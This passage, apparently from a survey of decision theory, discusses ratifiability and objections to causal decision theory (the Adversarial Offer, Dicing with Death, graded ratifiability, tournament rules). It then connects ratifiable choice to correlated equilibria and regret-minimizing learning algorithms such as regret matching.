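Others accept the intuition and change the theory. One could weight the loss from each possible mistake by its probability given the choice, then pick the act with the lowest expected loss. Under this rule, Mary would refrain, but Newcomb's player would still take both boxes, because taking one is certain to cost $1,000 and taking both costs nothing. The rule ranks unratifiable acts instead of forbidding them all. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood finds Egan's cases compelling and develops a theory meant to fit them while staying as close as possible to causal decision theory.

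The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues against such changes in *Push the Button*. If the intuition in Egan's cases is right, he argues, then preferences must be intransitive in another case, where an agent would prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. Ahmed finds this untenable and concludes that Egan's cases do not refute causal decision theory.

Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, is more sympathetic to the search for stable advice, but argues that no plausible theory can both provide it and satisfy Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, under that principle, an agent who would prefer A to B if they knew some event happened, and also if they knew it didn't, should prefer A to B without knowing which.

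Other objections to unratifiable acts don't rely on regret. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* treats a decision as the forming of an intention. An agent who decides on an unratifiable act forms an intention that immediately looks inferior to another, which again raises Plommer's question of how Mary could go through with shooting. Neal mentions Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's proposal to rule out decision rules that use quantities the agent lacks "stable access" to. Causal expected utility is such a quantity when it changes with each tentative decision. Even if Joyce is right about regret, he would still need to answer both objections.

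### The Adversarial Offer

The two sides have opposing intuitions about which probabilities matter in Mary's case. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a similar disagreement as a trade. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

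Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so its expected value is $0.75. He pays $1 for it and loses $0.25 on average. Evidential decision theory recommends buying neither box, which costs him nothing.

To apply the causal rule, let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, and box 2 is full unless she predicted box 2. So

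P(box 1 full) + P(box 2 full) = (*p*₀ + *p*₂) + (*p*₀ + *p*₁) = 1 + *p*₀

The total is at least 1, so at least one box is full with probability one-half or more. Buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Under the causal rule, then, at least one box is worth buying, whatever the buyer believes about the prediction.

No pure option is ratifiable:

| Act supposed | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of buying nothing |
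|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | At least $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | At least $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy nothing | At least $1.25 | At least $1.25 | $0 |

Once the buyer has picked a box, he agrees with the seller that it is worth less than he paid. Deliberating until he settles at fifty-fifty between the boxes doesn't help him if she can predict how he will break the tie. At that point he expects to gain $0.50 from either box, while she expects to gain $0.25 from him.

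Oesterheld and Conitzer also devised a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. If he expects to follow the causal rule on Tuesday, he expects to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20 on Monday. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers. A buyer who used the evidential rule on Monday would also pay if he knew he would use the causal rule on Tuesday.

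### Replies from causal decision theorists

One reply is that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough to run the scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs only a slight advantage. Suppose the buyer always takes a box and the seller predicts which one correctly 55% of the time. She can put $2.10 in each box she expects him to leave. At least one box then looks worth $1.05 or more to him, but the box he chooses contains $0.945 on average. People are at least this predictable in similar games. Over about 2.2 million rounds against visitors, an online rock-paper-scissors program won 61% more rounds than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code could predict its choices perfectly.

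A buyer does better if he has a coin that the seller can't predict. His only ratifiable option is then to take each box with probability one-half, which earns him $0.50 on average. The maxim of ratifiability protects him here, but the ordinary causal rule doesn't, because that rule is indifferent between tossing the coin and directly picking one of two tied boxes. But the seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. Then even the mixed acts are unratifiable, as in Halpern's red-box case.

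Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that causal decision theory recommends buying a box. He thinks a recommended option must maximise expected utility at the time of choice, and neither box does. On his view, the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, does better than an evidential decision theorist, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

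If she can foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing is intuitively still better than buying a box, which would remove the problem. He could also accept that the norms of rationality don't settle Tuesday's choice. Paying $0.20 on Monday is then sensible for someone who expects to buy a box foolishly. On this second reply, causal decision theory doesn't recommend the loss, but it gives a predictable buyer little guidance on Tuesday.

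Schwarz finds another example by Gallow harder to dismiss. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with. That box contains $0, the next contains $100, and the remaining one contains a debt of $100.

Say she has picked A. If she supposes that she will swap, she expects to end with B, so she expects B to be empty and A to contain the $100 debt. Swapping would then cost her $60, and keeping A would cost $100. If she supposes that she will keep A, she expects A to be empty and B to contain $100, so swapping would gain her $40. Swapping is therefore the only ratifiable act, yet agents who swap lose $60 and agents who don't swap lose nothing. So choosing ratifiable acts does not always protect an agent from a sure loss. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem, since the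 predictor leaves a debt in the first box of those who will swap.

Some causal decision theorists question what financial results can show. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average, and describes one in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can do best in every case, because a problem can reward people for using a rival theory. Their narrower complaint is that the buyer in the Adversarial Offer can keep all his money and chooses not to. That is harder to blame on the set-up than a two-boxer's failure to get the million, which the two-boxer never had the chance to take.

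Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing the causal rule. On Tuesday, a buyer could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday, which would avoid the certain loss. But this doesn't help when there is only one decision, and it can give odd results when there are more. Suppose someone has to decide whether to eat a peppermint on the day before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines them. The modified rule could then require them to take one box, just because they could have made a plan when they decided about the peppermint.

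Alternatively, the buyer could use several sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is probably empty. He would judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Buying either box could then look worse than buying nothing, so he would keep his money. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more than taking one under every set. This approach keeps the causal dominance principle but no longer gives each state the single probability needed to calculate U. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the Adversarial Offer is a "devastating counterexample" to causal decision theory in its usual form.

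### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) offers a different test, in which the agent turns down something useful. The man in Damascus can pay a small fee to let a coin decide where he goes. Death can predict his own choice of city but not the coin. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the calculation, with survival worth 10, death worth 0 and a fee of *d*. If *q* is the probability that Death is in Damascus, then

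U(Aleppo) = 10 × *q*

U(Damascus) = 10 × (1 − *q*)

U(coin) = 5 − *d*

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so one of them is always worth at least 5. The causal rule therefore never recommends the coin, however small the fee. Yet the coin gives the man an even chance of surviving, while he is almost certain to die if he picks a city himself. The fee also makes the coin unratifiable, as the one-cent charge did with Halpern's red and blue boxes.

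Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), object to the reasoning behind such verdicts. The man never believes he can escape Death, but he treats Death's location as independent of his own when he evaluates a city. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also accept Ahmed's case as a counterexample. They think it shows that causal decision theory uses too limited a set of hypotheses about what depends on what.

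Lu replies that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict people so well but not a coin, and that the intuition in favour of the coin becomes doubtful once we try to supply an explanation. Schwarz's post *Dicing with death* instead asks whether Death can also predict how a state of indecision will end. The average payoffs are as follows, if causal decision theory tells the man to remain undecided:

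| What Death can foresee, besides a straight decision | Undecided causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The zero for the evidential agent in the second row assumes that he goes straight to Aleppo, which his theory permits. Ahmed's objection depends on the third row, where only the evidential agent has a chance of surviving. Schwarz argues that causal decision theory doesn't recommend indecision there, because nothing is stable and so the theory recommends nothing. The same holds in his other case where Death foresees how indecision ends.

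Schwarz admits that this is awkward, but doubts that the coin is obviously right. If the fee were the loss of both arms, a man confident that he will use the coin would think that walking straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance and let him keep his arms. Schwarz still allows that some unstable options are better than others, and that deciding to toss the coin is the best of them when the fee is small.

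## Choosing when the ratifiable act is not the best one

Paying a small fee for Ahmed's coin is unratifiable but may still be the man's best option. An act can also be ratifiable without being the best option. Suppose an agent must choose among three acts, and a predictor who is almost never wrong has already predicted her choice.

| | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B | Predictor foresaw C |
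|---|---|---|---|
| Do A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Do B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Do C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she supposes that she does A, she expects about 9 from A and about 10 from B. If she supposes that she does B, she expects about 9 from B and about 10 from A. If she supposes that she does C, she expects about 1 from C and almost nothing from the others. So C is the only ratifiable pure act, and if she follows the maxim of ratifiability she gets about 1, when either of the other acts would bring her about 9. With the Nice Demon, she could choose the better of two ratifiable acts, but here there is only one.

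C is ratifiable as long as the predictor is right at least 90.5% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to have predicted either of the two acts the agent doesn't choose. Below that accuracy, an agent who settles on C expects more from A and B, because the predictor is too likely to have predicted one of them. For example, if he is right only 90% of the time, C is worth 0.9 to that agent and A and B are worth 0.95 each, so no pure act is ratifiable.

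Schwarz's 2014 post *Back to ratificationism?* describes a similar case with two opaque boxes. If the predictor foresaw that the player would open the black box, she put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If she foresaw the white box, she put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. Neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz then adds the option of opening neither box and receiving one cent. If the predictor foresaw this choice, she left both boxes empty. Taking the cent is now the only ratifiable pure act, although a player who opens either box is sure of at least a dollar.

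Schwarz traces the objection to Skyrms's book *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984). Gallow retells Skyrms's example in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* as a choice among three shells. The payoffs match those in the table above, except that the third act has a payoff of 1 whatever the prediction.

### What mixing A and B changes

Suppose the agent can randomise freely, and the predictor can predict the probabilities she uses but not which act results. If she does A or B with probability 1/2 each, then A, B and the mix are all worth 9.5 and C is worth nothing, so the mix is ratifiable. Another mix, which gives C a probability of 19/21 and A and B 1/21 each, is also ratifiable, because all three acts then have the same value, about 0.9. The half-half mix is by far the best of her three ratifiable options.

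In Schwarz's version, the good mix gives the white box a probability of about 99.9% and is worth about $999. Schwarz is tempted to conclude that such mixtures are always available, because an agent really chooses a state of mind, and being undecided is one. If so, an agent could follow the rule of picking the best ratifiable option and do well in both cases.

But if the device costs one cent, the half-half mix is no longer ratifiable, as with Halpern's red and blue boxes. C is again the only ratifiable option, and what the agent can get by following the rule falls from 9.5 to 1. The same happens if the predictor can foresee the device's result. Schwarz also asks what the agent should do if she dislikes leaving things open.

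Skyrms's model of deliberation doesn't need a device, but its answer depends on where the agent starts. If she begins with the three acts equally likely, she moves towards an even split between A and B. If she begins 95% sure that she will choose C, she becomes certain of C. Jumping directly to the best equilibrium would avoid this dependence, but Schwarz notes that such a jump, unlike each step in Skyrms's model, isn't a response to evidence.

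### The case for taking C anyway

Schwarz imagines a defence of the traveller who goes to be tortured in Homs. On this defence, Dionysos knew the traveller was rational, so he has already prepared the gas in the other two cities. The traveller can wish Dionysos had thought him irrational, but going elsewhere would only give him better news about the gas without removing it. Two-boxers defend their choice in the same way. An agent who takes C could also say that the predictor knew she would follow the maxim, and that A and B are therefore worth nothing.

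The parallel is imperfect because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the player believes about the prediction, whereas C has the highest causal expected utility only if the agent is already at least 90% sure that the predictor predicted C. She has little reason to be that sure unless she expects to choose C. The defence therefore works for someone already committed to the maxim, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt the maxim.

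Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, gives an argument against acts like C. Applied to the table above, it makes A and B worse, so that A pays 9 and B pays 8 whenever the predictor foresaw either of them, and keeps the other payoffs the same. A is now ratifiable, because B no longer looks better supposing she does A. C is still ratifiable but pays much less, so even a defender of the maxim should choose A. The change only made the alternatives to C worse, so if C had been right before, it should still be right, and therefore C wasn't right before.

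A defender could reply that B's payoffs were what made A unratifiable, so lowering them can turn A into the right choice. This reply is consistent, but it means that the agent originally gives up 9 because of an act that she won't do either.

### Testing sets of acts

One could instead revise the maxim. Egan had argued that no version of it could work, partly because of a three-option case he credited to the philosopher Anil Gupta, in which the maxim again selects an act that no sensible person would choose. Johan Gustafsson's reply, *A Note in Defence of Ratificationism* (2011), proposes a new version of ratificationism designed to give the intuitive answer in that case and Egan's others. It defends the idea behind the maxim but not the plain rule that one must always choose a ratifiable act.

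Schwarz sketches a revision that shows how this might be possible. The agent applies the test to sets of acts as well as to single acts, and values a set at the average value of its members. If she supposes only that she will do A or B, the set of A and B is worth about 9.5 and C is worth almost nothing, so the set is ratifiable. She picks the best ratifiable set and discards the acts outside it. If there is a stable state of indecision between A and B, she should be in that state. If there isn't, she may do either.

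This revision gives the intuitive answer without randomising, but it allows an act that fails the original test. Whichever of the two acts in the set she chooses, she will think that the other would have given her 1 more. Under the revision this is tolerable, because the same objection applies to both acts and C is much worse than either.

### Choosing among several ratifiable acts

When several acts are ratifiable, the agent could rank them by U, using her present beliefs. The ranking is sensitive to those beliefs, as Gallow's Cake in Damascus shows. A fairy godmother has left a cake, worth 10, in the city where she expects a traveller to go. The cake is 90% likely to be in Damascus if he goes there, and 60% likely to be in Aleppo if he goes there. Both cities are ratifiable. If he is initially equally inclined towards each, U is 6.5 for Damascus and 3.5 for Aleppo.

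Now suppose that five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and only one to Damascus, and that he starts out equally inclined towards each. He is five-sixths likely to go to Aleppo, which is now worth about 5.2, compared with about 4.8 for Damascus. Adding four duplicates of an option he had rejected has reversed his choice. One could object that a true duplicate should start with the same probability as the original, but Gallow answers that the choice still switches if the traveller is 5/11 likely to go to Aleppo and adds a second road with the same probability.

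The other rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest V, so it applies the evidential measure only to acts that pass the causal test. It never recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022), describes a case where it seems to bring back evidential reasoning. If the predictor foresaw the player choosing box A, she put $10,000 in it. If she foresaw the player choosing box B, she put $1,000 in it and had already paid $1,000,000 into the player's bank account.

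Both boxes are ratifiable, and B has a much higher V. But almost all of B's advantage comes from money that the player already either has or doesn't have. The choice itself gains the player $10,000 if they choose A, but only $1,000 if they choose B. Podgorski would therefore choose A, although he notes that the philosopher Robert Bassett finds both choices rational.

### Degrees of ratifiability

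That comparison of gains is the idea behind *Graded Ratifiability*, by the philosopher David James Barnett. In a choice between A and B, the degree to which A is ratifiable is

U(A given A) − U(B given A)

and the agent should prefer the act with the higher degree. An ordinary ratifiable act has a degree of zero or more, but an act below zero can still be the better of two unratifiable ones. In the three-act case, A has a degree of 9 against C, and C has a degree of 1 against A, so A is better. A and B each have a degree of −1 against the other, so they tie.

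Pruss arrived at the same rule in August 2025, before learning of Barnett's work. In one of his examples, box A contains $60 if the predictor foresaw B and $10 otherwise, while box B contains $50 if she foresaw A and nothing otherwise. Neither choice is ratifiable, but A's degree is 10 − 50 = −40 and B's is 0 − 60 = −60. The rule selects A, which seems right, since removing $10 from A would make the boxes symmetrical.

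The rule is harder to accept in Schwarz's case with two boxes and no third option. The black box has a degree of −$999,998 and the white box −$999, so the rule selects the white one, which pays $1. An evidential decision theorist would take the black one and get $2. Schwarz thinks that both decisions are irrational, because the player knows when choosing that the other box contains far more. Supporters of degrees can answer that this is true whichever box the player takes, so the player can only minimize the expected shortfall. But if the player can remain undecided in a way that the predictor can't foresee, the mix worth $999 is available and this answer no longer works.

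The rule also covers only two acts, and Pruss says he doesn't know how to extend it to more. Gallow shows why this is difficult with a case involving three boxes and a predictor who is right 80% of the time, with errors split equally between the other two boxes.

| | Predictor foresaw P | Predictor foresaw Q | Predictor foresaw R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take P | $0 | $150 | $0 |
| Take Q | $0 | $0 | $100 |
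| Take R | $50 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent supposes she takes P, P is worth $15 and Q $10, so P's degree against Q is 5. If she supposes she takes Q, Q is worth $10 and P $120, so Q's degree against P is −110. P therefore beats Q by 5 − (−110) = 115. By the same method, Q beats R by 80 and R beats P by 15. An agent who follows only these results prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, so she has no best choice.

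### Two ways out of a cycle

Podgorski compares every act with every other, as in a round-robin tournament. An act is permissible if it belongs to the *top cycle*, the smallest set of acts that each beat every act outside the set. In the three-act case, A and B tie and both beat C, so the agent may do either A or B. In Gallow's case, no smaller set meets this condition, so all three boxes are permissible.

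Gallow also uses the size of each win. He lists the agent's pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest, then works down the list, striking out any preference that would complete a cycle with those above it. He keeps P over Q and Q over R but strikes out R over P, so the agent takes P. If equally strong preferences compete, he considers the acceptable ways of ordering them and permits any act that comes first under at least one. The method adapts a voting rule devised by Nicolaus Tideman. Gallow's method also permits A and B in the three-act case.

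Gallow doesn't reject every unattractive ratifiable act. In a comment on Schwarz's post, he says the traveller should avoid Homs. If the traveller goes to Homs, it is better than the other cities by 5, but if he goes to either of the others, that city is better than Homs by 9. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, Homs would be better by 10 if he went there, and Gallow would then say he should go.

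Causal decision theorists are likely to object most to what Gallow says about dominance. In an example by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent points to a black or a white box and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expected the agent not to point to. She always predicts correctly for agents who point with their left hand, but only half the time for those who use their right hand. Pointing with the right hand costs $1. Agents who use their left hand therefore get nothing, while those who use their right get $49 on average. Yet whatever the boxes contain, pointing to the same box with the left hand would save $1, so each right-handed act is dominated.

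Gallow's rule selects the right hand. The preference for a right-handed choice over a left-handed choice of the other box has a strength of 98, while the preference for the left hand when pointing to the same box has a strength of only 2. The four preferences form a cycle, and the strong ones override the weak ones. Someone who takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem because of dominance will ask why dominance can be overridden here. Gallow replies that the dominating acts have a similar fault, since an agent who points left-handed is certain that the other box contains the $100. He argues that when every act is sure to be worse than some alternative, this can't rule out any of them.

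Podgorski's top cycle respects dominance in the sense that it never permits a dominated act without also permitting the act that dominates it. In this example, though, it contains all four acts, so it allows the agent to point left-handed and receive nothing. That is a lot to accept in order to keep that much of the dominance principle.

### When an extra option changes the choice

Adding an unattractive option can change what the plain maxim recommends. If the agent can do only A or B, neither is ratifiable and the maxim recommends nothing. Adding C, which yields at most 1, makes the maxim recommend C.

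Wedgwood's theory handles this case better. In the version that Podgorski examines, each act gets a score equal to its value minus the average value of all the available acts, both on the supposition that the agent does it. A and B score about 2.7 and C about 0.7. But the average depends on which acts are available, so a bad option can still affect the result. Podgorski gives a version of Death in Damascus with Babylon as a third city:

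| | Death foresaw Aleppo | Death foresaw Damascus | Death foresaw Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |

Without Babylon, Aleppo is 450 below its average and Damascus is 550 below, so Aleppo wins. Adding Babylon changes the shortfalls to 300 for Aleppo and 200 for Damascus, so Damascus wins, even though Babylon is never better than Aleppo. Wedgwood responds by excluding options that don't deserve serious consideration before taking the average. Podgorski finds this ad hoc. He also repeats an objection by the philosopher R. A. Briggs that a tiny improvement can make a terrible option undominated, which brings the problem back.

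Podgorski proves that any scoring rule must give up the causal answer to Newcomb's problem if it never lets a third act change how two others compare. Suppose a rule gives each act an overall score and meets this condition. Its comparison of A and B can then depend only on the values of A and B on the supposition that the agent does A and on the supposition that the agent does B. Now add an act C, where A and C have equal values on the supposition of A and both keep that value on the supposition of C. Nothing distinguishes A from C in a direct comparison, so they must have equal scores, and B must compare with both in the same way.

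But B can have different values on the suppositions of A and C, and A and C can have different values on the supposition of B. The comparison can therefore depend only on the value of each act on the supposition that the agent does it, which is V. The only sensible rule of this kind is the evidential one, and it requires taking one box.

Podgorski's tournament rule doesn't give each act a score, but adding an option can still change which acts it permits. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden describe three crates and a perfect predictor. If she foresaw A, crate A contains $1,000 and B contains $1,001. If she foresaw B, crate C contains $1. Otherwise the crates are empty. Between A and B alone, the rule permits only B. But C beats B by 1 and A beats C by 1,000, so adding C makes all three permissible. Podgorski accepts this, since each crate beats one of the others, and points out that the maxim would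 require the agent to take C and get nothing. He also shows that adding an option can't change which of the others are permissible unless the new option is itself permissible.

Gallow's rule lacks that protection. If the agent can take only P or R, R wins by 15. If she can also take Q, she should take P, even though Q is not permissible. But adding exact duplicates never changes which of the original acts are permissible under his rule, so the number of roads to Aleppo makes no difference. Under both his rule and Podgorski's, any act that beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison wins overall.

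## Equilibrium in games and learning rules with vanishing regret

In the problems so far, one agent chooses and a predictor has already acted. In a game, several agents choose at once, and the state each one faces is what the others do. If every player chooses a ratifiable act, the result is one of the standard equilibria of game theory. The argument starts from a lemma about a single agent.

### Knowing that one will learn and then choose

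Skyrms considers an agent who will make an observation before she chooses. She knows that she will update her beliefs on the result and then do an act with the highest causal expected utility, and she knows which act that would be for each possible result, including how she would break a tie. According to his *ratifiability lemma*, she can already be sure that she will do an act that is ratifiable now, before the observation.

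In the umbrella problem, getting wet is worth −10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is worth −1, and rain is 30% likely. Suppose the agent will hear a forecast before she leaves home. She thinks it has a one-third chance of predicting rain, which would make rain 80% likely, and a two-thirds chance of predicting a dry day, which would make rain 5% likely. She will take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain and leave it otherwise. If she now supposes that she takes it, she can infer that the forecast was for rain, so taking it is worth −0.2 and leaving it −8. If she supposes that she leaves it, leaving it is worth −0.5 and taking it −0.95. Both acts are therefore ratifiable before she hears the forecast, even though taking the umbrella has the higher U on her present beliefs.

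The general proof works the same way. Suppose that she might do act A, and let e₁ to eₙ be the results that would lead her to do it. After any of these results, A would be at least as good as every alternative B:

U(A given eᵢ) ≥ U(B given eᵢ)

She knows which act would follow each result, so supposing that she does A amounts to supposing that one of these results occurs. For every act B, then,

U(B given A) = Σ P(eᵢ given A) × U(B given eᵢ)

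This is an average with the same weights for every act. Since A is at least as good as B in each term, it is at least as good on average, so U(A given A) ≥ U(B given A). Any act she might do is therefore ratifiable.

The observation can be an experiment or just sitting and thinking, if thinking gives her new information. If she will learn nothing, the assumptions imply that she already knows what she will do.

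These assumptions about self-knowledge are so strong that nobody facing the Mean Demon can meet them, because neither act is ratifiable there. Without the assumption that the agent knows how she would break a tie, Skyrms finds exactly one consistent set of beliefs, the two-thirds point where deliberation settles. In the three-act problem where C is the only ratifiable act, an agent who meets the assumptions must already be certain that she will do C and get about 1. The lemma shows only that she can't know this much about herself and still have any doubt about what she will do, which gives her no reason to prefer C.

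### From one agent to several

Skyrms found the idea behind the lemma in an argument about games in Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). In that argument, each player receives some private information, updates on it, and chooses an act with the highest expected utility. This is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The players also start with the same probabilities.

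The lemma implies that every act a player might do is ratifiable at the start. Aumann concludes that the players are in a *correlated equilibrium*. This kind of equilibrium can be described using a mediator, who draws a combination of acts at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey.

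Let *p*(a, s) be the probability that the mediator tells a player to do act a while the others do s. The condition is that, for every recommended act a and every alternative b,

Σ *p*(a, s) × [*u*(a, s) − *u*(b, s)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. Dividing by the total probability of a turns *p*(a, s) into P(s given a), and the condition becomes U(a given a) ≥ U(b given a). A correlated equilibrium is therefore a set of probabilities on which every act that a player might do is ratifiable for that player.

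Aumann illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator never recommends a crash and gives each of the other three combinations a probability of one-third. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve.

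| Act recommended | U of swerving | U of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 4 | 3.5 |
| Drive on | 6 | 7 |

Both acts are ratifiable, and each driver gets (6 + 2 + 7) ÷ 3 = 5 on average.

In Aumann's account, a driver who treats their own act as evidence about what the other driver will do is really conditioning on the information that led to the act. A driver who has heard the mediator's advice learns nothing more about the other driver by following it, so V and U are equal when the driver chooses. Eells claimed something similar for all reflective agents, but here it follows from how Aumann describes the players.

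A *Nash equilibrium* is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' acts are independent under the shared probabilities, so a player's own act gives no information about the others' acts (*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, 2016). Skyrms reaches pure Nash equilibria by assuming that the players know their own acts at the start. The shared probabilities must then assign probability 1 to one combination of acts, so everyone knows what everyone will do, and each act is a best response to the rest.

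Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2, while the other drives on and gets 7. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Both acts then have an expected payoff of about 4.67, and learning one's own act does not change either expected payoff. The mediator's correlated advice benefits the drivers because it gives each an expected payoff of 5, which no mixture of these equilibria does.

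The assumption that players start with the same probabilities matters a lot. Aumann describes a zero-sum game in which both players expect to gain 3, because each sees a two-thirds chance of winning 9 and a one-third chance of losing 9. Every act available to either player is ratifiable given that player's beliefs, but the two players' beliefs can't both be accurate.

### External and internal regret

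Players who meet repeatedly can also get probabilities from the record of past rounds, and they can use that record to check how well they chose. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, imagine someone who sells a decision-making program and doesn't want the client to complain later that some simple alternative would have done better. Cumulative regret measures how much better the best such alternative would have done over all the rounds, and different kinds of regret compare the program with different sets of alternatives.

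Suppose the learner did act aₜ in round t, when the state was sₜ, and that T rounds have passed. *External regret* compares the learner's rewards with those of one fixed act. Divided by the number of rounds, the external regret against act b is

(1/T) × Σ [*u*(b, sₜ) − *u*(aₜ, sₜ)]

and the learner's external regret is the highest of these figures for any b. *Internal regret* compares the learner's rewards with those from replacing every play of one act by another. In Blum and Mansour's example, the client complains that every time the program bought IBM shares it should have bought Microsoft. The internal regret for doing a instead of b is

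D(a, b) = (1/T) × Σ [*u*(b, sₜ) − *u*(a, sₜ)]

where the sum now covers only the rounds in which the learner did a. In both formulas the states stay exactly as they were.

A learner can have no external regret but large internal regret. Suppose she plays each move of rock-paper-scissors a third of the time, and her opponent plays rock whenever she plays rock, paper whenever she plays scissors, and scissors whenever she plays paper. With 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, her average payoff is 0. The opponent has also used each move a third of the time, so any fixed move would have averaged 0 as well, and her external regret is zero. But if she had played rock every time she played paper, she would have won those rounds instead of losing them, so D(paper, rock) = 2/3.

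Internal regret has a direct connection to ratifiability. Let *z*(a, s) be the share of all rounds in which the learner did a and the state was s, and let *z*(a) be the share in which she did a. Grouping the rounds by state gives

D(a, b) = Σ *z*(a, s) × [*u*(b, s) − *u*(a, s)]

The observed frequency of state s in the rounds where she did a is *z*(a, s) ÷ *z*(a). If we use these frequencies as the probabilities P(s given a), then

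D(a, b) = *z*(a) × [U(b given a) − U(a given a)]

Since *z*(a) is positive for any act she has played, D(a, b) is zero or less for every b exactly when U(a given a) ≥ U(b given a) for every b. So she has no internal regret exactly when every act she has played is ratifiable relative to the observed frequencies. The expression in brackets is the philosophers' anticipated regret, calculated from the record instead of from her beliefs. In rock-paper-scissors, paper isn't ratifiable, because rock would have earned 2 more in the rounds where she played paper.

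External regret against b is the sum of D(a, b) over all other acts a, so a learner with no internal regret has no external regret. When there are only two acts, the sum has one term and the two kinds of regret are the same.

If no player in a game has internal regret, the frequencies form a correlated equilibrium. The weaker condition that no player has external regret guarantees only a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to a fixed act before hearing the mediator's advice. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, shows that the two notions differ in how they treat identical copies of an act. Suppose the mediator in Chicken tells a driver to swerve left if the other driver will swerve, and to swerve right if the other will drive on. Both swerves have the same payoffs, but a driver who hears "left" knows that the other will swerve, and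 so does better to drive on. Splitting one act into two has therefore destroyed the correlated equilibrium.

### Keeping regret low

A learner has *vanishing* regret if her average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. She can't achieve this with a deterministic rule if the environment can predict her next act. Blum and Mansour show that such an environment could make her fail in every round, while some fixed act would have failed in at most 1/N of the rounds, where N is the number of acts. The man in Damascus has the same problem if Death can predict him perfectly.

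Randomising solves this problem, as long as the environment can't foresee the outcome of the random choice. One method gives every act a starting weight of 1. After each round, the learner reduces each act's weight in proportion to the loss it caused or would have caused, and picks her next act with probabilities proportional to the weights. With N acts and losses between 0 and 1, her total external regret after T rounds is at most 2 × √(T × ln N) if the rate of reduction is suitable. For two acts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 167, or less than 0.017 a round.

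Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, give a method for internal regret that they call *regret matching*. After each round, a player does the following:

1. She notes the act a that she has just done.
2. For each alternative b, she calculates D(a, b) from all the rounds so far in which she did a.
3. She switches to b with probability D(a, b) ÷ μ if D(a, b) is positive, and with probability 0 if it isn't. The constant μ is large enough for these probabilities always to add up to less than 1.
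4. With the remaining probability, she does a again.

Suppose a driver has played ten rounds of Chicken. She drove on in six of them, and the other driver swerved in two of the six. She swerved in the other four, and the other driver swerved in three of those. Then

D(drive on, swerve) = [2 × (6 − 7) + 4 × (2 − 0)] ÷ 10 = 0.6

D(swerve, drive on) = [3 × (7 − 6) + 1 × (0 − 2)] ÷ 10 = 0.1

If μ is 20 and she has just driven on, she swerves next time with probability 0.03. If she has just swerved, she drives on with probability 0.005. She needs to know the history and her own payoffs, but not the other driver's payoffs.

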